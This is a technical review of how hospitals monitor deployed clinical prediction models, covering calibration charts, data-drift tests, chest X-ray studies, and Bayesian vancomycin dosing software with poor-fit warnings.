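Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. The first two checks need it because they weight patients by how unlikely their treatment was. A better model makes positivity less plausible, since clinicians have more reason to follow its predictions every time.

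In simulations with 12 kinds of change, a chart that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a change in the whole population but among the slowest in some other cases. Of the charts that took treatment into account, those that checked for extreme predictions were consistently the best at detecting changes. Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected people who had the less common treatment, but slowed it when the change affected those who had the more common one.

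Feng and colleagues consider the check for extreme predictions, using data from routine care, a reasonable choice for this model. It avoids both the initial study and the random assignment. But they acknowledge that the model may first need recalibration to make it accurate for every kind of patient. This is strong calibration, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as utopian. The check also detects only underestimates of risk. It would flag a group with a predicted risk of 40% if the true risk were 60%, but not if the true risk had fallen to 20%, so some patients could receive unnecessary drugs without triggering an alarm.

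### Assumptions that routine care cannot confirm

A hospital can't check these assumptions from its own records. To test conditional exchangeability, it would have to know what would have happened to treated patients without treatment. Feng and colleagues concede that nobody can verify the assumptions behind the charts that use weights and routine data. Their preferred option needs fewer assumptions, but it still assumes conditional exchangeability, which is doubtful wherever clinicians know things that aren't in the record.

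Feng and colleagues reply in part that the method can tolerate some error. In the 2024 paper, they deliberately violated the assumption of constant selection bias by making clinicians rely more on an unrecorded risk factor. In the worst case, when this reliance increased at the same moment as the risk changed, the chance of detecting the change in risk fell by 30%. They consider this case unlikely because clinicians would have to know exactly when the model began to fail.

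That reply is not fully convincing, because one event can change both patients and treatment without anyone noticing a fault in the model. The San Francisco data may be an example, since the department changed its approach to antiemetics in the same monitoring period as the pandemic.

Random assignment is a stronger answer, and a hospital can estimate the harm it would cause. Suppose the hospital withholds antiemetics from a random tenth of flagged patients, or 100 of every 1,000. If the model's 40% prediction is right, 40 of those 100 will vomit, compared with 20 if they had been treated. If the untreated risk rises to 60%, the hand-worked chart with a limit of 4.5 needs about 40 untreated patients to detect the change, which means flagging about 400. Twenty extra cases of vomiting per 1,000 flagged patients might be acceptable if patients consented and staff could treat them promptly. Withholding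 antibiotics from patients with a high risk of sepsis would be much harder to justify.

The 2022 version mentions the milder option of withholding the model's recommendation for some randomly chosen patients, where this is ethical. Clinicians could still treat those patients on their own judgement. If clinicians had been following the model too closely, this would leave more high-risk patients untreated, but the untreated patients would not be a random sample.

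### A chart that needs only predictions and outcomes

Franck and colleagues proposed a simpler cumulative sum chart for calibration in October 2025. It needs no access to the model's inputs or workings, so a hospital could use it on a vendor's closed product. The user first describes a fault worth catching, such as true odds that are twice the predicted odds. For each patient, the chart then adds

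W = log(probability of the outcome if the fault is present / probability of the outcome if the model is right)

to a sum that can't fall below zero. For a patient with a predicted risk of 40%, doubling the odds gives a risk of about 57%. If the event occurs, W is ln(0.57/0.40), or about 0.36. If not, it is ln(0.43/0.60), or about −0.34. An event in a patient with a predicted risk of 5% adds 0.64, because it is more surprising. As in the San Francisco method, the control limit comes from simulated outcomes and moves with the patients' predictions.

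In simulations with one observation at a time and a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each step, the chart ran for an average of about 230 observations before a false alarm when the model was well calibrated. When the true odds were double the predicted odds, it signalled after an average of 37. Franck and colleagues also tested it on a program that distinguishes vehicles from animals in photographs. They trained the program without pictures of aeroplanes or birds, then introduced them after 8,000 other images. The chart signalled after 47 of the new pictures. But only two of four charts, each designed for a different fault, detected the problem. A user who doesn't know which fault to expect would therefore have to run several charts and accept either more false alarms or stricter limits.

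The team did not test the chart on patients, and the chart does not account for treatment. In the nausea example, with 30% of treated patients vomiting, the chart for underestimated risk would stay near zero, while the chart for overestimated risk would slowly climb and eventually signal. Franck and colleagues advise users to find out why calibration has changed before they recalibrate, which might keep the hospital from lowering predictions that are already too low. The hospital could also restrict the chart to untreated patients, but it would then need the same assumptions about how clinicians decide whom to treat.

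## Detecting changed patient data before outcomes are known

Some outcome labels arrive late or not at all. A hospital may never have labels for a model that reads chest X-rays, because somebody would have to pay a radiologist to recheck the images. Without these labels, the hospital can compare its current patients, or the model's current predictions, with those from a period when the model worked well.

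Even when the outcome is in the record, someone has to build a way to collect it. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes how Stanford does this for models its own researchers develop. The system stores each prediction with the patient's identifier and the time. A separate program for each model later searches the record for the outcome, such as a readmission within 30 days of discharge.

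Hospitals can save money by labelling only a sample of patients, but the sample can become outdated. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients are men. Suppose the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, so the check shows an error rate of 9.2%. If the patient mix changes to 90% women and the hospital keeps its old sample, the check still shows 9.2%, but the real error rate is 18.8%. A test for changed inputs would alert staff that the sample needs updating.

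### Inputs, combinations of inputs and predictions

The simplest detectors compare one input at a time. For a numerical input such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two groups. If 30% of the reference patients were under 60 and 40% of recent patients are, the gap at age 60 is 0.10. With n₀ reference patients and n₁ recent ones, the test signals at the 5% level if the largest gap exceeds

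1.36 × √((n₀ + n₁) / (n₀n₁))

For numeric variables such as age, the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of earlier and recent patients. It signals a change when the gap exceeds a limit that depends on the sample size. At the 5% significance level, the limit is 0.086 with 500 patients in each group, so a gap of 0.10 triggers a signal. With 100 in each group, the limit is 0.19 and the same gap doesn't. For categories such as sex, a chi-square test compares the observed counts with those expected if the patient mix hadn't changed.

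A hospital that tests each of a model's 91 inputs at the 5% level should expect four or five false alarms every time it runs the tests. Dividing the 5% among the 91 tests prevents most of these, but it raises the limit for 500 patients from 0.086 to about 0.13, so the tests miss smaller changes.

Single-input tests also miss changes in how inputs occur together. Fever and a high white cell count might each be as common as before but no longer occur in the same patients. Detecting this requires a test of the joint distribution of all the inputs. For images, researchers usually first compress each picture into a few hundred numbers with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to rebuild the image from those numbers. Testing these numbers can detect differences that nobody records. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example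 of an eye-screening model that ends up mainly in hospitals with poorer imaging, and notes that the characteristics defining such groups are often unmeasured.

A hospital can also compare only the model's predictions. This reduces 91 inputs to one number per patient, and it works on a vendor's closed product. A change in an input the model doesn't use will not cause an alarm. Guan and colleagues suggest also monitoring the model's confidence and how often it predicts each category. Michigan's count of sepsis alerts was a crude detector of this kind.

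### A two-sample test by hand

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a common test for joint distributions, and it works on predictions too. It asks whether patients resemble others in their own group more than they resemble patients in the other group. With m reference patients x, n recent patients y, and a similarity k that equals 1 for identical patients,

MMD² = (1/m²) Σk(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σk(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σk(xᵢ, yⱼ)

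The first two terms are the average similarities within each group, and the last is twice the average similarity between the groups. If the groups are identical, the result is zero.

In a small example, two of four reference patients have both a fever and a high white cell count, and the other two have neither. Among four recent patients, two have only a fever and two have only a high count. Half of each group has a fever and half has a high count, so testing each input separately shows no difference. Suppose the similarity between two patients is 1 if they match on both inputs, 0.5 if they match on one and 0.25 if they match on neither. Within each group, half of the comparisons (including each patient with themselves) match on both inputs and half on neither, so the average similarity is 0.625. Every comparison between the groups matches on exactly one input, so the average similarity between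 them is 0.5.

MMD² = 0.625 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.25

To judge whether 0.25 is large, the hospital can use a permutation test, which Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. The hospital pools the patients, divides them into two groups at random, recalculates the statistic and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The P value is the share of random divisions that give a statistic of at least 0.25.

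Eight patients can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and 54 of these give an MMD² of 0.25 or more. The P value is 54/70, or 0.77, so the test gives no evidence of a change. With 40 patients in each group and the same proportions, MMD² is still 0.25, but random divisions average about 0.02, and fewer than one in 100,000 would reach 0.25.

### Changed patients and tests in seven Toronto hospitals

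Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, applied this test to the predictions of a mortality model. They used records of 143,049 patients (mean age 68) from the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. The model was a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in time order. Starting 24 hours after admission, it predicted every day whether the patient would die in hospital within two weeks, using 91 inputs that included laboratory tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports.

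The team chose its detector by adding artificial changes to the data, such as random noise, and comparing how well several methods detected them. Applying maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's predictions worked best. They then trained models on one group of patients and tested whether other groups differed from it, including patients from other hospitals and later periods.

| Change | Did the detector signal? |
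|---|---|
| Different mix of men and women | No |
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and the difference grew as age fell |
| Patients from nursing homes or acute care institutions | Yes |
| Model from community hospitals used in academic ones | Yes |
| Model from academic hospitals used in community ones | No |
| More sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) at two hospitals | No |
| Changed number of BNP tests (for heart failure) at one hospital | Yes |
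| Changed number of D-dimer tests (for blood clots) at the same hospital | Yes |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Not overall, but yes in April 2020 |

Subasri and colleagues report that the changes they detected lowered the model's AUROC, its AUPRC or both. AUPRC averages the positive predictive value over different levels of sensitivity, so it falls when more of the flagged patients survive. The two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. When the team moved the community-hospital model to academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07 but AUPRC fell by 0.26, so whether the move was harmful for them depends on the measure.

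The changes in testing affected some groups more than others. AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. After the BNP change, it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system, and after the D-dimer change, it fell by 0.16 for those with digestive disease. One change happened in 2015 and the other in 2018, but the paper is inconsistent about which came first. The standard errors come from retraining the model five times with different random starting weights, so they do not account for chance variation in small patient groups. Some of the larger drops may therefore be partly due to chance.

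The distribution of predictions stayed about the same after the laboratories changed the troponin test, so the change produced no signal. The predictions could still have become less accurate.

### What retraining recovered

The team replayed the records from March 2019 to August 2020 and each day tested the latest 14 days of patient data for a change. Retraining the model whenever the detector signalled a change worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best settings used 1,000 hospital stays per test, a P value threshold of 0.01 and the previous 60 days of data for retraining. Retraining for too long made the model overfit recent patients and lose what it had learned from earlier ones.

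Over those 550 days, a threshold of 0.01 would produce five or six false alarms if the daily tests were independent. But two consecutive windows share 13 days of patients, so false alarms would tend to occur on consecutive days.

The paper reports that drift-triggered retraining raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving the model alone. A gain that large is hard to believe because AUROC cannot exceed 1. The original model would have had to score 0.56 or less, barely better than chance, but its AUROC for the main groups of diagnoses was between 0.75 and 0.87. An improvement is plausible, but its reported size may be an error. The team also appears to have chosen its settings using the same 18 months, which would make the gain look larger than a hospital should expect on new data.

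A separate experiment tested ways to train a model for use in different hospitals. Training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by an average of 0.04 in both academic and community hospitals. A model first trained only on community hospitals raised it slightly more in those hospitals, by 0.05, but the difference is small compared with the variation in the results. Adding more data from community hospitals made the model less accurate at academic ones, so a larger training set doesn't always help a model handle unfamiliar patients.

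Detection does not need outcome labels, so the detector can warn staff early, and they can then check the model or switch it off. They cannot repair the model until outcomes are known, because retraining needs those labels.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) describe an early attempt at Microsoft and Stanford to monitor X-ray models without labels. They trained a model on Stanford images to detect ten categories of finding, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. They then retrained its final layers on images from a Spanish hospital up to 2012 and replayed that hospital's images from 2014.

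Soin and colleagues' system tests whether recent X-rays differ from a reference set in three respects: the details stored with each image (such as the patient's age and the viewing angle), an autoencoder's compressed description of the picture, and the model's predicted probabilities. They found P values too erratic to track, so they standardised the test statistics, weighted them and combined them into one score. In their experiments with simulated drift, the score followed the model's AUROC well enough for them to call it a strong proxy for performance.

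Their evidence has two weaknesses. They assumed that the relationship between images and diagnoses stayed the same, which excludes concept drift. And in early 2014, just as the test period started, the Spanish hospital's dataset began to switch from labels that software had extracted from reports to labels by radiologists, so the labels alone could have changed the AUROC.

Kore and colleagues studied a real change, the arrival of COVID-19, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, near Toronto. Their model predicted 14 findings. To test for the change, they compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, leaving a 30-day gap between the periods. When too few patients came in, they extended the period until they had 500 images.

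The model's AUROC, averaged over the findings, stayed about the same through the first wave of COVID-19. But an MMD test that combined compressed images with the model's predictions detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, with a delay. Radiologists could easily see the change too, because hazy patches in both lungs had suddenly become common and fewer patients came in with other illnesses. Since the published result is for the combined test, it doesn't show how much of the signal came from the images. In later simulations, a test using only the predictions was nearly as sensitive as the combined test.

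A steady AUROC doesn't prove the model was safe to use. The model can recognise hazy lungs as well as before without identifying the new disease. The average AUROC can also hide problems with individual findings. When the researchers simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, the overall scores changed by less than 3%, but those for some findings changed more. Tracking every finding separately is more sensitive, but Kore and colleagues found the results very noisy.

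### How many images a detector needs

Kore's team also simulated smaller changes by replacing part of the recent sample with patients of one type. With 4,000 images in each group, the combined test detected an increase in men only after they had replaced 40% of the sample with men, which would raise the proportion of men to 70% if it started at 50%. With 500 images, the test never came close to detecting the change, even when they replaced half of the sample. Because 500 images were enough to detect the effect of COVID-19, the pandemic must have altered the data far more than this.

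Sensitivity also varied by age group. The test detected a change when 5% of patients were replaced with patients aged 18 to 35, but needed 30% for patients aged 65 and over. The researchers could not fully explain the difference. It may be partly because young adults were only 6% of patients, so the 5% replacement nearly doubled their share, while the 30% replacement raised the share of older patients from 62% to about 73%. A hospital that relied on this test would detect an increase in some age groups much later than in others.

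At the average rate in the Trillium dataset, collecting 4,000 suitable images takes about a month. A small hospital could need several months, and by then many patients' outcomes might already be known. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* reports success with control charts in simulations of only 100 images a day, but the simulated changes were large, such as a switch from adults' X-rays to children's.

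### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

The main objection to all these detectors is that inputs can change without harming anyone, and a model can fail without any visible change in its inputs. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested the first point using two public chest X-ray models.

Each model turns an image into 1,024 numbers, which form a vector h. Its final layer multiplies them by a table of weights W and adds constants b to produce the outputs:

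z = Wh + b

If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b equals Wh + b, so the outputs stay the same however large δ is. The researchers made six changes of this kind. A detector that monitored a compressed form of the 1,024 numbers raised an alarm for all six, although no prediction had changed, while one that monitored the outputs raised no alarms.

The researchers then altered real images in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the brightness. The first detector raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the output detector in 52%. Both had false-alarm rates of 3% to 7% on unaltered images, so most of the alarms on altered images were responses to the alterations. The researchers also tried to predict how much each alteration would worsen the Brier score (the average squared residual). Predictions based on the 1,024 numbers were no more accurate than a simple average from other alterations,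 but those based on the average change in the predicted probabilities were much more accurate, with a typical error of 0.007 compared with 0.015.

A detector based on the 1,024 numbers estimated losses in AUROC better than any other, including the output detectors. Badea and colleagues therefore argue that an alarm should show what it measures. An alarm about changed images might lead staff to check a scanner or a software update, while one about worse predictions might justify human review or a return to an earlier version of the model. The experiment used artificial alterations, and the two main models had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the researchers' own minimum of 0.75. Two better models gave the same result for changes that did not affect the outputs.

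If the inputs keep the same distribution during concept drift, so do the predictions, because an unchanged model gives the same prediction for the same inputs. A test that uses only inputs and predictions then cannot detect the failure, however many patients it includes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the realistic example of a model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccines existed. It would greatly overestimate the risk once most patients were vaccinated, because two patients could have similar X-rays but very different chances of survival.

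### Testing for harm with few labels

The 2025 position paper by Dolin and colleagues offers a partial reply. They want hospitals to test separately for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. The second test begins with a margin τ, the largest loss the hospital will tolerate. If M₀ is performance before deployment and M₁ is performance now, the test compares

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  with  H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

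A hospital that finds a change in its data would run this test before concluding that the model had become worse, and then look for the groups the change affects most. The test distinguishes harmless changes from harmful ones, but it requires some labels. At a 5% significance level, a tolerable loss should cause a false alarm in at most about 5% of tests. For hospitals that run many tests at once, the paper refers to methods that limit the share of alarms that are false.

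The number of labels needed is still large. Suppose a model was right for 90% of 1,000 patients before deployment and is right for 82% of 200 recently labelled patients, and the hospital tolerates a loss of up to 5 percentage points. The loss is 8 points, 3 more than the hospital tolerates, with a standard error of about 2.9. That gives a z-score of about 1.0, short of the 1.64 needed for significance at the 5% level. The hospital can be fairly sure that the model has become worse, but not that the loss exceeds 5 points. To show that, it would need about 600 recent labels if accuracy stayed at 82%.

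Dolin and colleagues suggest several ways to get useful labels with less work or delay. Staff could first label the most informative patients, such as those whose predictions are least certain. They could also use an outcome that arrives sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. But after concept drift a model can be confident and wrong, so starting with the least certain predictions may miss the worst errors. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that substitute labels can also become less reliable. They present these as open problems and don't test the full framework on a working clinical model. Their tests also assume that patients within each period are independent, which is doubtful during an outbreak.

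The framework's test for concept drift uses inputs and labels together, so it needs labels from the start. A hospital that collected labels only after an input alarm would still miss this kind of failure. It could instead label a small random sample of patients continuously, but at 50 patients a month, it would take a year to collect the 600 labels in the example.

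## Dosing software that warns when a patient does not fit the model

Software that proposes drug doses gets outcome labels quickly, because a laboratory can measure the drug in a patient's blood within hours. But each patient may have only one to three measurements, which is very little evidence for deciding whether the model fits that person.

Model-informed precision dosing uses a population model, built from other patients' drug levels, to predict the drug concentration in a new patient from facts such as weight and kidney function. The software then corrects the prediction using a blood sample and proposes the next dose. In *Tutorial on model selection and validation of model input*, Taylor, Poweleit and colleagues (2023) warn that the accuracy of the result depends heavily on the choice of population model.

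Hospitals often use the method for vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections that can damage the kidneys. Miller's (2023) training slides for Nebraska pharmacists, *Vancomycin PK & InsightRx Refresher*, give the usual target as an AUC of 400 to 600 mg·h/L. AUC here means the area under the drug concentration curve over 24 hours, not the measure of how well a model ranks patients. In *Model-informed precision dosing of vancomycin in clinical practice*, Swartling, Hamberg and colleagues (2024) call the method the preferred way to dose by AUC, though hospitals have been slow to adopt it.

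### The Bayesian fit

Guo, van Hest and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Predictive Performance of Bayesian Forecasting for Vancomycin Concentration*, used a typical population model for patients in intensive care. It predicts clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour, as

clearance (L/h) = 4.58 × (creatinine clearance / 100) × e^η

Creatinine clearance measures kidney function in mL/min. The term η is the patient's departure from the typical value and has a standard deviation of 0.389 across patients. A similar equation, with its own η, gives the volume through which the drug spreads.

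After a blood test, the software looks for the values of η that minimise

O(η) = Σ (y − f(η))² / σ² + Σ η² / ω²

Here y is a measured level, f(η) is the level that the model predicts for a patient with departures η, σ is the standard deviation of the error, and ω is the standard deviation of each η across patients. The residual term grows as the predicted curve moves away from the measurements, and the penalty grows as the patient departs from the typical one. If errors and departures both follow bell curves and σ is constant, the minimum gives the most probable η. The population model's contribution is called the prior, because it describes what is likely before anyone has measured the patient's blood.

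### A level of 24 where the model predicted 15

Suppose a patient with a creatinine clearance of 100 mL/min receives 1,650 mg of vancomycin a day as a continuous infusion. The model predicts a steady level of 15 mg/L, but the laboratory reports 24. If the error has a standard deviation of 2.7 mg/L, the standardised residual is

(24 − 15) / 2.7 = 3.3

Measurement error alone would produce a gap this large in only about one in a thousand samples, but that estimate depends on the assumed error. The error formula in Guo and colleagues' model gives a standard deviation of 3.8 mg/L at this concentration, which lowers the standardised residual to 2.3.

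If the prediction of 15 came from a good fit to the patient's earlier samples, 3.3 is a strong sign that something is wrong. If this is the first sample, the patient may just clear the drug slowly, because with the model's spread in clearance, about one patient in seven would have a first level of 24 or more.

RxKinetics' *Bayesian calculation detail*, a help page for another dosing program, advises users to rule out errors in giving the drug, drawing the blood and recording the times before they treat a patient as an outlier. The main possibilities call for different checks:

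| Possible cause | How it could produce the gap | What the clinician should check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling time | With intermittent doses and a half-life of 6.5 hours, a sample taken 4.4 hours earlier than recorded would read 24 instead of 15 | The actual times of the dose and the blood draw |
| Contaminated sample | Blood from the line that carries the drug contains extra vancomycin | Where staff drew the blood; if in doubt, repeat the test from another site |
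| Changing kidney function | A fall in clearance of just over a third would eventually raise the level from 15 to 24 | Recent creatinine results and urine output, then another drug level |
| Unsuitable model | The model comes from patients who clear the drug faster | Whether the patient resembles those patients, and whether another model fits better |

Miller tells pharmacists that levels drawn during an intermittent infusion are often inaccurate, and would probably exclude them and repeat the test. A sample taken at an unplanned time between infusions is still usable if the software has the correct time. In one of Miller's training cases, a patient's creatinine rises from 0.9 to 2.0 mg/dL, a sign of kidney injury. The cautious response is to hold the drug, measure the level 12 to 24 hours later, and resume once it is below 15 mg/L. It would be wrong to change the model because of a failing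 kidney or to lower the dose because of a contaminated sample.

### How the fit hides a bad measurement

The software's fit can make a large residual almost disappear. In the example, the predicted level is 15e^(−η), so the objective is

O(η) = ((24 − 15e^(−η)) / 2.7)² + (η / 0.389)²

Its minimum is at η = −0.43, so the software estimates that the patient's clearance is 35% below typical. The fitted level is 23.1 mg/L, which reduces the standardised residual from 3.3 to 0.3. The clearance estimate is only 1.1 standard deviations from typical, so the penalty isn't alarming either.

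Now suppose the sample was contaminated and the true level was 15. The patient's real AUC is 15 × 24 = 360, slightly too low, but the software estimates 23.1 × 24 = 554 using a model that appears to fit well. If it aims for 480, it will propose cutting the dose by about 13%, which would lower the real AUC to about 310 even though the patient needed more of the drug.

Gastonguay, in *Considerations for Assuring Quality Tools*, illustrates the same problem with an erroneous measurement that pulls the estimate far from the patient's true curve. He warns that predictions can look accurate even when estimates of quantities such as clearance are unsound, and that this kind of fit typically doesn't include a measure of its precision.

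A second sample makes the disagreement visible. If the next level is 15 mg/L, the fitted level is 19.2 mg/L, which misses both measurements, with standardised residuals of 1.8 and −1.6. The residuals don't show which sample was wrong, or whether the patient changed between them. With intermittent doses, the software can also adjust the volume of distribution, and with two quantities to adjust, it can often fit two measurements closely even if one measurement is wrong.

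Three samples are still too few to test whether residuals are random over time. The usual 95% limits for the correlation between successive residuals are about ±1.96/√n, or ±1.13 for three residuals. A correlation can't exceed 1, so no result could be significant. Three residuals would all have the same sign by chance in a quarter of patients. Insulin delivery systems have enough data for such tests because they receive a glucose reading every few minutes.

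A hospital can pool forecasts from many patients to find faults that no single patient's data would reveal. Guo and colleagues did this with 2,435 vancomycin levels from 408 patients in two Dutch hospitals. Forecasts were typically too low, by a median of 3.4% when they used only the previous day's data and by up to 11.5% when they also used older data. Clearance tended to fall during the stay, even after the model allowed for changes in creatinine clearance, so older samples reflected better kidney function than the patients now had.

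The team got better results by fitting one day at a time and using each day's estimate as the centre of the next day's prior. With two days of data, the middle half of the errors then ran from −7.7% to 7.7%, compared with −15.2% to 11.9% for one day. For a true AUC of 480, those errors correspond to estimates of 443 to 517 with two days of data and 407 to 537 with one.

### Weakening the prior

If a patient is unlike those behind the model, the software can give the penalty less weight, an approach called flattened priors. The objective becomes

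O(η) = Σ (y − f(η))² / σ² + w × Σ η² / ω²

with w below 1. In the vancomycin example, a weight of 0.5 moves the fitted level from 23.1 to 23.5 mg/L. That is an improvement if 24 is the true level, but if the sample was contaminated it makes the error slightly worse.

*Comparing two-sample log-linear exposure estimation with Bayesian model-informed precision dosing of tobramycin* shows both outcomes in a simulation. The researchers used one of two published models, Alghanem or Hennig, to simulate adults with cystic fibrosis receiving tobramycin, another antibiotic. They then estimated the patients' AUC with the same model, with a wrong one, and with a simple calculation from two samples that uses no population model. The table gives the share of estimates they counted as accurate.

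| Source of simulated patients | Right model | Wrong model, full prior | Wrong model, prior weight 0.5 | Two-sample calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alghanem | 76.6% | 56.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% |
| Hennig | 55.7% | 45.3% | 48.0% | 41.1% |

Flattening helped slightly with one wrong model and hurt with the other. In both cases, using the right model would have helped far more. *Predictive Performance of Bayesian Methods to Forecast Vancomycin Concentration* reports that a form of flattening improved forecasts in critically ill children. The approach therefore seems useful for some patients, but a hospital shouldn't apply it to everyone.

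In 2021, Jasmine Hughes and Ron Keizer of the dosing software company InsightRX addressed this with a method that selectively flattens priors. Their paper, *A hybrid machine learning/pharmacokinetic approach*, reports that the method outperformed the standard fit.

### Averaging several models

Another response is to run several population models and give more weight to those that fit the patient's levels. One common scheme uses each model's objective function value, a measure of fit closely related to O above:

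weight of model i = e^(−Oᵢ/2) / Σ e^(−O/2)

If one model has a value of 2 and forecasts 20 mg/L, and another has a value of 6 and forecasts 12 mg/L, their weights are 88% and 12%. The combined forecast is about 19 mg/L.

Witta and Wicha (2026), in *Evaluation of a model averaging algorithm for model-informed precision dosing*, tested this on a hypothetical drug. They built six models that differed only in typical clearance, from 1 to 32 L/h, and simulated 1,000 patients from each. Each method used two drug levels after the fourth dose to forecast two levels after the sixth.

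The six single models had median errors between −9.7% and 24.8% across all 6,000 patients, and median absolute errors between 11.4% and 25.7%. Averaging all six reduced these to −1.7% and 9.5%. The average was about as accurate as a model the researchers had re-estimated on the whole simulated population, which few hospitals could do for their own patients.

Averaging only the models with the lowest and highest clearance gave a median error of 0.1%, because their errors were in opposite directions. When all the models in a combination erred in the same direction, averaging could only approach the accuracy of the best one. For example, averaging the two models with the highest clearance still gave a median error of −7.6%.

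The simulation favoured averaging because its patients differed in only one respect and the full set of models always included the correct one. Real patients differ in many ways at once. Averaging also offers little protection from a bad sample, because a contaminated level of 24 would shift weight towards the models that best fit 24.

Weights based on fit can't be calculated before the first sample, so the basic method weights every model equally. In *Machine learning-based model selection and averaging outperform single-model approaches*, van Os, O'Jeanson and colleagues (2025) report that machine learning can improve on a single model at that stage.

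Adding models doesn't help if none of them suits the patient. *Evaluation of population pharmacokinetic model predictive performance in adults on hemodialysis* tested six vancomycin models on 5,084 levels from 1,246 patients, and none met all the study's thresholds for acceptable performance. Averaging models looks more promising for stem cell transplant patients. In *Towards precision dosing of vancomycin*, only one of 21 models had a median error within 10% before any blood test, but 13 predicted too low and eight too high, so averaging could cancel out some of the error.

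### Poor-fit warnings and model switching

Several products warn users when the model fits a patient poorly. According to InsightRX's *Go beyond a simple dosing calculator*, the warning lets users check their entries or choose another model. Miller's slides show that InsightRX labels the fit good, intermediate or poor, and Miller tells pharmacists not to consider predictions reliable when the fit is poor. InsightRX (2023) announced FitAssist, an optional feature that assesses whether flattened priors are likely to help a particular patient.

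DoseMe's *Empowering Precision* (2025) describes a Model Fit Indicator and a newer Model-Switch Suggestion, which checks the fit as data arrive and proposes alternative models. RxKinetics may highlight the level in red and display an "outside of expected range" notice. It also shows how far the fit has moved from the population model. The elimination rate changed by 17% in its example of a good fit and by 46% in its example of a poor one. This shift is useful to see alongside the residual, because the contaminated sample in the vancomycin example left a residual of almost zero but moved clearance by 35%.

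Miller works through one case of switching models by hand. The patient's measured level was 10.7 mg/L, and the four models she tried gave fitted levels of 8.69, 9.03, 9.22 and 9.75. She chose the last, partly because its individual curve nearly matched its population curve. But the error had a standard deviation of 2.7 mg/L, so even the worst fit was within one standard deviation of the measurement. Such small differences are weak evidence for one model over another, and trying more models makes it more likely that one will match a faulty level by chance.

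Miller also rejects a fifth model whose predictions looked close, because its curve had an odd shape and it was designed for patients with a body mass index above 40. Hughes, Faldasz and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of a Vancomycin Pharmacokinetic Model Selection Algorithm*, left the same model out of their algorithm. In their experience, small changes in the recorded sampling time could greatly shift the model's estimates.

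Their algorithm chooses a model by age, sex, body mass index and creatinine, so the choice doesn't depend on one suspicious drug level. They built it on data from 384,876 patients and tested it on another 144,811, where it beat simpler selection rules on every measure except bias before the first blood test. All four researchers work for InsightRX or own part of it. A much smaller intensive care study, *Subgroup-based model selection to improve the prediction of vancomycin concentrations*, found a modest gain. In 67 treatment episodes kept for validation, subgroup selection had a mean absolute error of 28.4%, compared with 30.2% for the single best model, but its bias was slightly worse.

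These studies test the software's predictions but not its warnings. Independent evaluations of how often a poor-fit label is right, or whether patients do better when pharmacists follow a suggestion to switch, are hard to find. A hospital could check the labels against its own records by comparing the error in the next forecast after good-fit and poor-fit labels. It would also need to count the cases in which a good-fit label followed a sample that staff later found to be faulty.

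### Calculating a dose without a population model

If no model fits, Miller advises pharmacists to recheck the data, take a level at a different time and consult the hospital's antibiotic specialists. They can also calculate the AUC directly from two levels. In another of Miller's cases, a patient received 1,750 mg every 12 hours, with levels of 30.4 mg/L at 9:00 and 14.6 at 18:00. The elimination rate is

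k = ln(30.4 / 14.6) / 9 = 0.081 per hour

Extending the curve to the end of the infusion and the next scheduled dose gives an AUC of about 590, near the top of the target range. Exposure rises in proportion to the dose, so 1,250 mg every 12 hours would lower the AUC to about 420.

The two-sample calculation could serve as a fail-safe mode for dosing software, since it does not depend on whether the patient resembles anyone else. *Implementing Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models* suggests that it may be preferable in critically ill patients until Bayesian models become more precise. The tobramycin simulation gives only mixed support, because the calculation did better than the wrong model in one set of patients and worse in the other. *Vancomycin AUC24 Estimation for Children with Bayesian Forecasting and First-Order Equations* notes that the calculation also needs two well-timed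 levels at steady state, whereas a Bayesian fit can start from one level. A patient whose kidneys are failing may never reach steady state, and with no prior to restrain the estimate, an error in either level directly affects the dose.

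## Fault detection and fail-safe dosing in insulin delivery systems

Automated insulin delivery systems act on a model's output, whereas decision support only advises. They treat type 1 diabetes, in which the body no longer makes the insulin it needs to control blood glucose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, usually every five minutes, an algorithm calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it through a thin tube. A single device can therefore detect a problem with its data, enter a fail-safe mode and warn the user, sometimes within half an hour, while a hospital has to organise these steps between departments.

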